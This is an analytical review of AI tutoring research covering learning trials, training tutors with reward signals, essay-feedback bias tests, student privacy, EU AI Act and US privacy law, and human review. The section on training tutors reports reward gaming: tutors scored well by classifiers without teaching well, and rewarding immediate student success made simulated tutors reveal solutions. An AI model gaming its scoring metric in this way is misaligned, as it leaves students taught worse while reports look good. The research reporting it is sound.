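The easiest way to add teaching knowledge to a language model is to write it into the prompt. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this approach with nearly a thousand high-school students. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. Classes at a school in Turkey revised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions during autumn 2023. Some practised with their notes and textbook, some with GPT Base, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and some with GPT Tutor. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor had a more detailed prompt containing the solution to each problem, common student mistakes, teachers'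 advice on feedback and an instruction to offer hints without giving the answer away.

Every session ended with an exam that students took without help. For each chatbot, the table shows the average score of students who had no chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

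GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores unchanged, so its safeguards prevented the drop. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam.

Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. But students did not do noticeably worse in the exam on the problems where its reasoning was most often wrong, so Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main damage came from relying on the chatbot, not from its mistakes. GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to withhold them, so the trial can't separate the effects of these two safeguards.

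A rule outside the chatbot can also discourage students from asking for answers. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee to practise mathematics with or without an AI tutor. Separately, they required some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on (a mastery rule) and let the others progress more freely. Copying an answer from the tutor helps little under this rule, because the student still has to solve the next question.

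The mastery rule made students attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row by 29 percentage points. The rule alone did not clearly improve scores on a test a week later. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three points higher on the material from that exercise than those without it, but the difference was only marginally significant and was based on a single test question. Still, the trial is close to the direct test of stopping rules that earlier studies lacked, and it gives little reason to treat three right answers in a row as proof of learning.

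### Training a model to teach

Developers who control a model's weights can train it as well as prompt it. They can fine-tune it on transcripts of good tutoring, although Adak and colleagues cite a study in which this made the model less factual and worse at reasoning. They can also use preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies to the same student. In reinforcement learning, the model tutors simulated students and receives a reward for conversations that score well.

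Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning both depend on how the developer scores a reply. Suppose one reply states the answer, and another asks the student to find a common denominator. A student model predicts a 0.9 chance that the student gets the next step right after the first reply and 0.6 after the second. A judge of teaching quality scores them 0.2 and 0.8. If the developer's score counts only the student's success, training will favour stating the answer. If it averages the two numbers, the question scores higher, at 0.70 against 0.55. Adak and colleagues describe work by Scarlatos and others that combines these two kinds of score, and simulations by Dinucu-Jianu and others in which rewarding immediate success made the tutor reveal more solutions.

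A learner model can therefore shape a chatbot's teaching even if the finished tutor doesn't contain one, and its errors can pass into the chatbot too. If the model that predicts a student's next answer works better for strong readers, training may favour explanations that suit them.

Another language model or a small classifier usually scores the tutor's replies, and a tutor can score well without teaching well. Borchers and Shou used a classifier that detects praise of effort and indirect correction of mistakes. Llama 3 8B got the highest ratings, although it sometimes produced garbled text and gave the three requested suggestions only about a third of the time. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) examines what happens when developers optimise a score for adaptivity, and its subtitle says that optimising a pedagogical metric "degrades LLM tutoring". The paper also points out that most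 scoring schemes judge the tutor's moves one at a time and don't check whether they suit the learner.

*Learning to Prompt* (2026) leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and trains a separate component to choose among several teaching prompts. A language model provides the training signal by rating simulated conversations on 14 criteria. The researchers then tried the system with Dutch high-school students (N = 656). The component chooses prompts by subject and topic, so it can treat French differently from geography, but it doesn't account for what the student already knows.

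Few studies measure learning. Of the 88 that Adak and colleagues examined, 76 provided evidence of teaching quality or something stronger, 10 measured learning gains in real students, and one tested delayed recall or transfer to new material. Many of the others were not designed to show learning gains. Still, most of the evidence that chatbots teach well shows only that their replies look like good teaching.

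### The same essay from a different student

The fairness measures for learner models compare predictions with students' actual answers. Feedback on an essay has no single right answer, so researchers use a counterfactual test. They give a model the same essay twice, change only the information about the student, and compare the feedback. Anyone who can send prompts to the model, including a school, can run this test.

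*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 student essays that contained gendered words. One experiment swapped these words, which made up 0.84% of the text, turning "he" into "she" or "mother" into "father". The other left the essays unchanged and stated the writer's gender in the prompt.

With all six models, changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback more than the reverse. Only the GPT and Llama models responded to the stated gender. Feedback tended to support the writer's autonomy when the cues were male and was more controlling when they were female.

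The asymmetry is hard to interpret because the 300 essays with male words were not the same essays as the 300 with female words. One set may have contained more that a swap could change. The experiment with a stated gender avoids this problem because it used the same 600 essays throughout. The measured distance shows that the feedback differed, but a reader has to judge which version is better.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models, all from 2024 or earlier, for feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays. They added a sentence about the student to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation," and identified the words in the feedback that appeared significantly more often with one label than with its comparison. Students labelled by race, language or disability often received more praise and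 less substantive criticism for identical work.

The pattern for race and gender was less stable than the others. For labels about learning needs or motivation, 63% to 72% of the most distinctive words were the same on both essay topics. For identity labels, the overlap was 24% to 38%, although the researchers note that many of the differing words were near-synonyms. When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

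Some of these differences could be good teaching. A student who is below the expected standard may need comments on fewer points at a time. Changing the criticism of an argument because of the writer's race is much harder to justify. Students whose tutor withholds criticism also have less to work on in the next draft, but neither study tested whether they learned less.

A school can withhold a student's race or disability from the model, but this may not be enough, because language models can infer a writer's identity from an essay, according to research cited by Tan and colleagues. Neural diagnosis models similarly inferred students' countries from their answers. Hooshyar and colleagues write that fine-tuning leaves some of a model's original biases in place and may introduce others. For a school using an outside company's model, the practical course is to repeat the counterfactual test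 whenever the model or the prompt changes.

### What happens to the conversation

Tutoring conversations can reveal much more about a student than answer records do. A student explaining why homework is late may mention an illness or a divorce. The Taipei platform that Chung and colleagues tested recorded and timestamped every message, code edit and submission.

Software can replace names, addresses and schools with placeholders before a message leaves the school. A sentence such as "my mum teaches the other maths class" is harder to remove. It contains no name but identifies the student to anyone at the school. The writing itself may also give clues to the student's identity, as in the essay studies.

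Data minimisation means sending only what the task requires. To produce a hint about adding fractions, a language model needs the problem and the student's working, and perhaps a note that the student is a beginner. It doesn't need the student's name or last year's results. Borchers and Shou's method could help a developer decide what to leave out. If removing a piece of information doesn't change the replies, there is little reason to send it.

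A school could also run a model on its own computers, so no outside company receives the messages. It could then use only models it can download and afford to run. On a basic server without a graphics processor, the one-billion-parameter Llama model in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' test took nearly 27 minutes to make 40 predictions for one student. The school would also have to protect the stored conversations itself.

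Adak and colleagues describe tutors that carry a profile or memory from one turn to the next. If a tutor keeps this information as text notes between sessions, the notes are easier to erase than the traces of a student in a trained model, because someone can find and delete them. But copies may survive in logs or later summaries. A stored note such as "struggles with fractions" also has no update rule, so it stays unchanged until something rewrites it, even if the student starts answering correctly. Letting students and teachers read and correct the notes would address both the privacy problem and the teaching problem.

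### Who sees the answers in a federated diagnosis?

A method can protect students from one observer and expose them to another. *Privacy-Preserving Heterogeneous Multi-LLM Federated Inference for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Boyapati, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which three language models estimate a student's mastery of each skill. The system adds random noise to each model's estimates, following the rules of differential privacy, and averages the results into one profile.

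The noise is meant to stop outsiders from learning about a student from the published profile. It doesn't protect the student's answers from the companies that provide the models. The method sends the answers to each of three companies, whereas an ordinary chatbot would send them to one. The paper acknowledges this and assumes that the companies will not misuse the answers. For stronger protection, it suggests running models locally, altering the answers before sending them, or sending only the features relevant to the skills.

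The paper reports that at ε = 2 the noise raised the average error by only 0.40%, which is hard to reconcile with its formula. With three skills, the noise on each estimate would average 1.5, although the estimates lie between 0 and 1. If the system cuts the results back to that range, an estimate of 0.7 would become exactly 0 or 1 about 72% of the time. Either the experiments used much less noise than the formula requires, or the profiles would be little use to a teacher.

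### A learner model beside the chatbot

In the hybrid tutor that Hooshyar and colleagues recommend, the chatbot could receive the learner model's estimate in its prompt and use it as evidence for its explanation. The language model could also label the skills and mistakes in a conversation so that a specialised model can trace them. A learner model with readable rules, such as Responsible-DKT, would let a teacher check part of the reasoning behind the estimate.

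The Taipei trial is the best evidence for combining a learner model with a chatbot. All its students had the same chatbot, so the gain of 0.15 standard deviations came from the learner model that chose the problems. Standard Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) would have failed there, because students rarely got a program right on the first try and its estimates would have shown that nobody ever learned. Chung and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps many possible descriptions of a student and, after each problem, gives more weight to those that fit the evidence, which includes a language model's count of the student's serious attempts and its rating of how productively the student used the chatbot.

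Students with adaptive problems also had more productive conversations, by that rating, and spent more time on the platform. The extra time statistically accounts for nearly all of the gain, but it was not randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause.

The trial leaves two parts of the hybrid idea untested. It compared adaptive problems with a fixed sequence, not with a simpler learner model, so it doesn't show how much the evidence from conversations added. Since everyone had the same chatbot, it also can't show whether a chatbot explains better when it is given the estimate. Borchers and Shou's results give some reason to doubt that it does, as does a study of Spanish tutoring that Adak and colleagues cite, in which chatbots told to write for a certain level drifted away from that level in long conversations.

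Help from the chatbot also makes right answers weaker evidence of knowledge. In the earlier BKT example, one right answer raised estimated mastery from 0.5 to 0.82. Suppose a chatbot helps students without the skill to answer correctly 60% of the time, instead of the 20% the model assumes. Of 100 students, 45 with the skill and 30 without it would then answer correctly, so the correct estimate is 0.60. A tutor that still used 0.82 would end practice too early for the students who relied on the chatbot most. Students who used GPT Base did better in practice but worse on exams. To correct the estimate, the learner model would need a record of how much help students received before each answer, or some answers given with the chatbot switched off.

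Neither component corrects the other's bias. A slip rate that is wrong for weaker readers stays wrong when a chatbot explains the result fluently, and the explanation may make the estimate more convincing to a teacher. If a language model rates conversations, it could also mark down students who write in a second language, which would lower their estimated mastery. The Taipei results by prior experience and school type don't show whether this happens.

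Privacy depends largely on which way information flows between the learner model and the language model. A learner model on the school's own server could send the chatbot just the current problem and a one-word level, such as "beginner". In the Taipei design, a language model instead analyses the student's conversations and code to improve the learner model's estimate, which requires more of the student's data than BKT does.

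## Which ethical and legal requirements can be built into the system?

If a school decides that its chatbot must never receive a student's name, a developer can enforce this by leaving the name out of every message. If the school wants a teacher to review important decisions, software can hold each decision back, but the teacher still has to review it. No program can settle whether ten-year-olds should spend their mathematics lessons with a tutoring system at all.

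| What meets the requirement | Examples | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A hard limit in the software | No webcam input, automatic deletion of chats, no change of course without a teacher's approval | Staff find a way around the limit |
| A procedure that software supports | Logs of each estimate, human review, appeals | Nobody reads the logs, or the reviewer approves everything |
| A judgement that people make | What schooling is for, which definition of fairness to use, when not to use a tutor | The school leaves the choice to the company by default |

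### Which tutors are high-risk under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Hooshyar and colleagues describe education as a high-risk domain, but the Act lists only four uses, which Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, sets out:

- deciding admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results "steer the learning process"
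- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

A mastery-learning tutor seems to fit the second use, since it evaluates what a student has learned and uses the result to choose more practice. In *Education and vocational training*, the European Commission interprets the category more narrowly in its examples. A learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to help decide grades. A companion for neurodivergent students that adapts materials and pace is not, because it is not meant to determine grades or assess learning. A Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) model that only picks exercises might therefore fall outside the category until a teacher counts its mastery report towards a grade.

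The boundary is still unclear, because every learner model assesses learning in some sense. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also include under the third use systems that judge a student's current knowledge to determine the most suitable next course or training module. A tutor that opens the next unit does much the same on a smaller scale. The Commission keeps the course-selection systems in the high-risk category even though teachers can override them, because classifying a student wrongly could harm their later opportunities.

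The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as a calculator that averages grades, but not systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person. A learner model does this for every student, so its developer probably can't use the exemption.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new date.

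| Rule | Date it applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data for finding bias | Summer 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk education systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities, which would normally include state schools, must comply by the 2030 deadline even without such a change. A private school could keep using an unchanged older AI tutor indefinitely.

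Developers also have few official standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management, so developers must still decide for themselves how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

### The ban on inferring emotions

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing pattern, but not from the content of written text.

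A tutor therefore may not use a webcam to work out whether a student is bored. The system described earlier that scored students' chats for confusion would probably be lawful, because it worked from what they wrote. Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that future versions of Responsible-DKT could include hidden variables such as engagement or fatigue. Whether this would be legal depends on the data used to infer them. An engagement score based on how often a student skips questions carries little risk under this ban, but one based on facial video would probably be illegal.

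Developers can meet this requirement by blocking all images of faces from reaching the model. The law leaves schools to decide whether to infer emotions from text, which some students may find just as intrusive.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Some of the group labels that a fairness audit needs are legally sensitive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. The amended AI Act allows developers to use such data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union sets these conditions:

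- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the developer applies strong privacy measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends first.
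- The developer's records explain why the data were necessary.

Gender, poverty and reading ability are not special categories, so a poverty comparison like the one on Eedi would come under the ordinary GDPR rules. A comparison by ethnicity or disability would have to meet all six conditions.

The first condition is easier to satisfy than it may look, because synthetic records can lose the difference an auditor is looking for, as with the weaker readers' slip rate discussed earlier. A developer could demonstrate such a loss to show that real records are necessary.

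The ban on sharing is harder to work with. A school may have too few students from one ethnic group for a reliable audit, but it can't simply pool their records with another school's. Each school could share only its totals, but totals for very small groups may identify someone, and adding enough noise to prevent that could hide the bias.

Deletion also makes it harder to repeat an audit. A developer who deletes the group labels after correcting a gap will need to collect them again to audit the retrained model.

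The 2026 amendment extended the permission to schools that use a system and to developers of systems that are not high-risk. A company whose tutor only picks exercises can now use this legal basis to check it for ethnic bias, but the amendment does not require it to.

### GDPR, FERPA and COPPA

Two American laws matter most here. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers records at schools that receive federal education funding. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services that collect data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

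| Requirement | Technical measure |
|---|---|
| GDPR: collect only necessary data | Send the chatbot the problem and the student's working, without a name or full history |
| GDPR: let people see and correct their data | A learner model that students can inspect and challenge |
| GDPR: erase data on request, with exceptions | Delete the records and stored profile, with unlearning for traces in the trained model |
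| GDPR: restrict significant decisions made solely by automated means | Hold the decision until a person has reviewed it |
| GDPR: assess high-risk processing in advance | List everything the system releases, and test it with privacy attacks |
| FERPA: let parents inspect records and request corrections | Export each estimate with the answers behind it |
| FERPA: keep the school in control of how a company uses its records | Separate storage and access permissions for each school |
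| COPPA: keep children's data no longer than reasonably necessary | Automatic deletion dates for answers and conversations |
| COPPA: obtain separate parental consent for disclosures the service doesn't need | A consent setting that blocks the transfer |

Under the COPPA consent rule, a company needs separate consent to disclose children's data to another company for AI training, because the FTC does not regard such disclosure as integral to a service. A tutoring company therefore needs to keep the data it uses to teach a child apart from the data it passes on for training. Deleting old answers by a set date does not remove their traces from a model already trained on them.

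FERPA gives parents, and students once they turn 18, the right to see the student's school records within 45 days of asking. A mastery estimate that the school keeps would normally count as one. The right to request a correction covers only inaccurate records, not disagreement with a grade or another substantive judgement. A parent could use it if the system had recorded a right answer as wrong, but it might not help if the parent accepts the recorded answers and thinks the model's slip rate is unfair.

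The GDPR's rule on automated decisions depends on how much a decision matters. One extra fractions exercise is unlikely to count as significant, but a move to a lower course might. A teacher's signature does not necessarily exempt a decision from the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a school that nearly always follows a tutor's placement score could have trouble arguing that its teachers make the decision.

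### Letting students inspect and challenge the estimate

An open learner model shows students the system's estimates about them, often as a bar for each skill. Some let students dispute an estimate. Bull and Pain's Mr Collins, a 1995 system for learners of Portuguese, recorded the student's confidence alongside the system's. If the two differed, the student could argue for a change and answer a test question to support it.

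There is some evidence that students benefit from seeing their estimates. Long and Aleven (2017) tested an open learner model in the equation tutor Lynnette, in two classroom experiments with 302 students in total. In the first, students who had the open learner model learned more. In the larger second experiment, it helped only when students also shared control over which problems to do. Long and Aleven measured learning, enjoyment, self-assessment and choice of problems, but not whether students noticed wrong estimates.

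Students may be poor judges of such errors. Some overestimated their exam results after practising with GPT Tutor. A student who feels confident may never challenge an estimate that is too high, also because challenging it would mean more work. Appeals are therefore more likely to correct underestimates than overestimates. They may also favour students who are confident enough to complain or whose parents have time to help.

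In the BKT example, three right answers already make up for a wrong first one, so an appeal that consists of three more questions of the same kind gives the student nothing beyond ordinary practice. A weaker reader may also fail the appeal because the questions are still hard to read. An appeal should test the disputed assumption, for example by having a teacher read the question aloud.

Researchers could test open learner models directly by showing some consenting students a deliberately wrong estimate, counting how many challenge it, and correcting it afterwards.

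### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Teachers do override mastery decisions, but this does not always help students. Ritter, Yudelson and colleagues (2016), in *How Mastery Learning Works at Scale*, studied a year of use of Cognitive Tutor, where teachers could move students on before the system judged them ready. These overrides were associated with poorer performance, especially among struggling students, and the researchers think the overrides probably caused it. Teachers may have made many of them more to keep up with the timetable than to correct the model.

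In the LearnLM trial on Eedi, human tutors checked each of the language model's messages before a student saw it and approved 76.4% with little or no change. The tutors clearly did more than click "approve", but the approval rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. They could also read the conversation, whereas a teacher reviewing a mastery decision may see only a number.

Developers can reduce the workload by sending teachers only the least certain estimates. *Knowing When to Defer* withheld about a fifth of predictions this way. For a class of 30 students and ten skills, a fifth would still leave 60 estimates to review. This filter would also miss confident mistakes, such as the estimate of 0.11 for weaker readers whose true chance of having the skill was 0.27.

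New evidence would help a reviewer more. Suppose 100 students pass a skill and five of them don't have it. A teacher who sees only the passing estimates can't tell which five. If the tutor asks everyone one more question a week later, with a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1, about four of the five will answer wrongly, along with nine or ten of the others. The teacher could then talk to about 14 students and find about four of the five who need help. Weaker readers would be among the 14 more often than they should be, but a conversation with a teacher harms them less than a wrong placement.

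### Is teaching itself an ethical matter?

Holmes (2022) argues in *Ethics of AI in Education* that it is too narrow to treat ethics mainly as privacy, fairness and a chance to object, as this section has so far. The article summarises a paper Holmes wrote with nine colleagues. They argue that most work on AI ethics concentrates on data and how computers analyse it, while educational AI also raises the much older ethical questions of education itself.

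They give four examples:

- the purpose of learning, such as passing exams or helping students develop as people
- the choice of pedagogy
- whether technology should replace teachers' work or support it
- who has access to education

Holmes notes that many systems follow "instructionism", which treats learning largely as receiving instruction, although learning scientists dispute this approach. A tutor built on it could protect every record and treat every group equally but still give students a poor education. The article also quotes the researcher du Boulay, who observes that nobody needs ethical approval to deploy such a system in normal teaching, whereas university research with the same students would usually need it.

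Pedagogical grounding is hard to separate sharply from ethics. Responsible-DKT's mastery rule treats two right answers in a row as evidence of mastery, which reflects a view of what it means to know something. Setting a threshold of 0.95 involves a judgement about how much practice a slower student should do to avoid a gap later. Both choices are ethical as well as technical, even if developers call them "pedagogical", because developers are deciding for other people's children.

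But the argument does not show that a pedagogically well-grounded model is fair or private. If pedagogy is part of ethics, grounding covers only that part, and the other parts still need their own evidence. Even if all the requirements are ethical, it is still useful to distinguish them by the tests they need.

Holmes's argument also raises the standard for grounding. A model may follow its stated teaching principles perfectly even if those principles are poor. Checking that estimates rise after right answers can't show whether the principles are good, so teachers, parents and students need a say in which ones the developer adopts. Holmes adds that failing to innovate has an ethical downside too. Before rejecting an imperfect tutor, a school should compare it with the help students would otherwise get, which may be very little.

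### Writing ethical rules into the model

Hooshyar and colleagues propose that developers embed rules on ethics and data protection in a neural-symbolic model. They write that personal information would then become "less identifiable" and the system would respect privacy by design. They do not describe or test any such rule.

Privacy limits on collection, access and retention belong in the software around the model rather than in the model, where the proposal puts them. By the time the model applies a rule to a student's answers, the system has already collected and stored them. A rule about how to predict the next answer also cannot delete those records or stop an employee from opening them.

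Weighted rules are also unsuited to absolute prohibitions. Suppose a developer extends the model to recommend moving students to a slower course, and adds a rule against doing so without a teacher's approval. If the other evidence gives a score of 3 and the rule contributes −2, the total is 1, a probability of 0.73, and the model still recommends the move. Training could also shrink the rule's weight. The developer could fix a very large negative weight by hand, but a simple check outside the network that stops the software from moving a student without a teacher's approval would be safer and easier to inspect.

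Explicit rules could still help with appeals. Responsible-DKT's non-mastery rule requires three wrong answers. If a teacher accepts that one of them came from a misprinted question, the developer can remove that answer from the student's facts and recalculate the prediction. With two wrong answers, the rule no longer applies, and the teacher can see that in the computation graph. Deep knowledge tracing could also recalculate without the answer, but it would not show why the prediction had changed.

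A principle can be built into the system only after someone has turned it into a condition that a computer can evaluate. For example, "respect the student's autonomy" could become "let the student decline a recommended exercise". That rule is easy to enforce, but it gives the student little autonomy if the course itself should not have been assigned. Fairness rules are also difficult to build in because most definitions of fairness concern whole groups, so they cannot be checked using a single student's graph.
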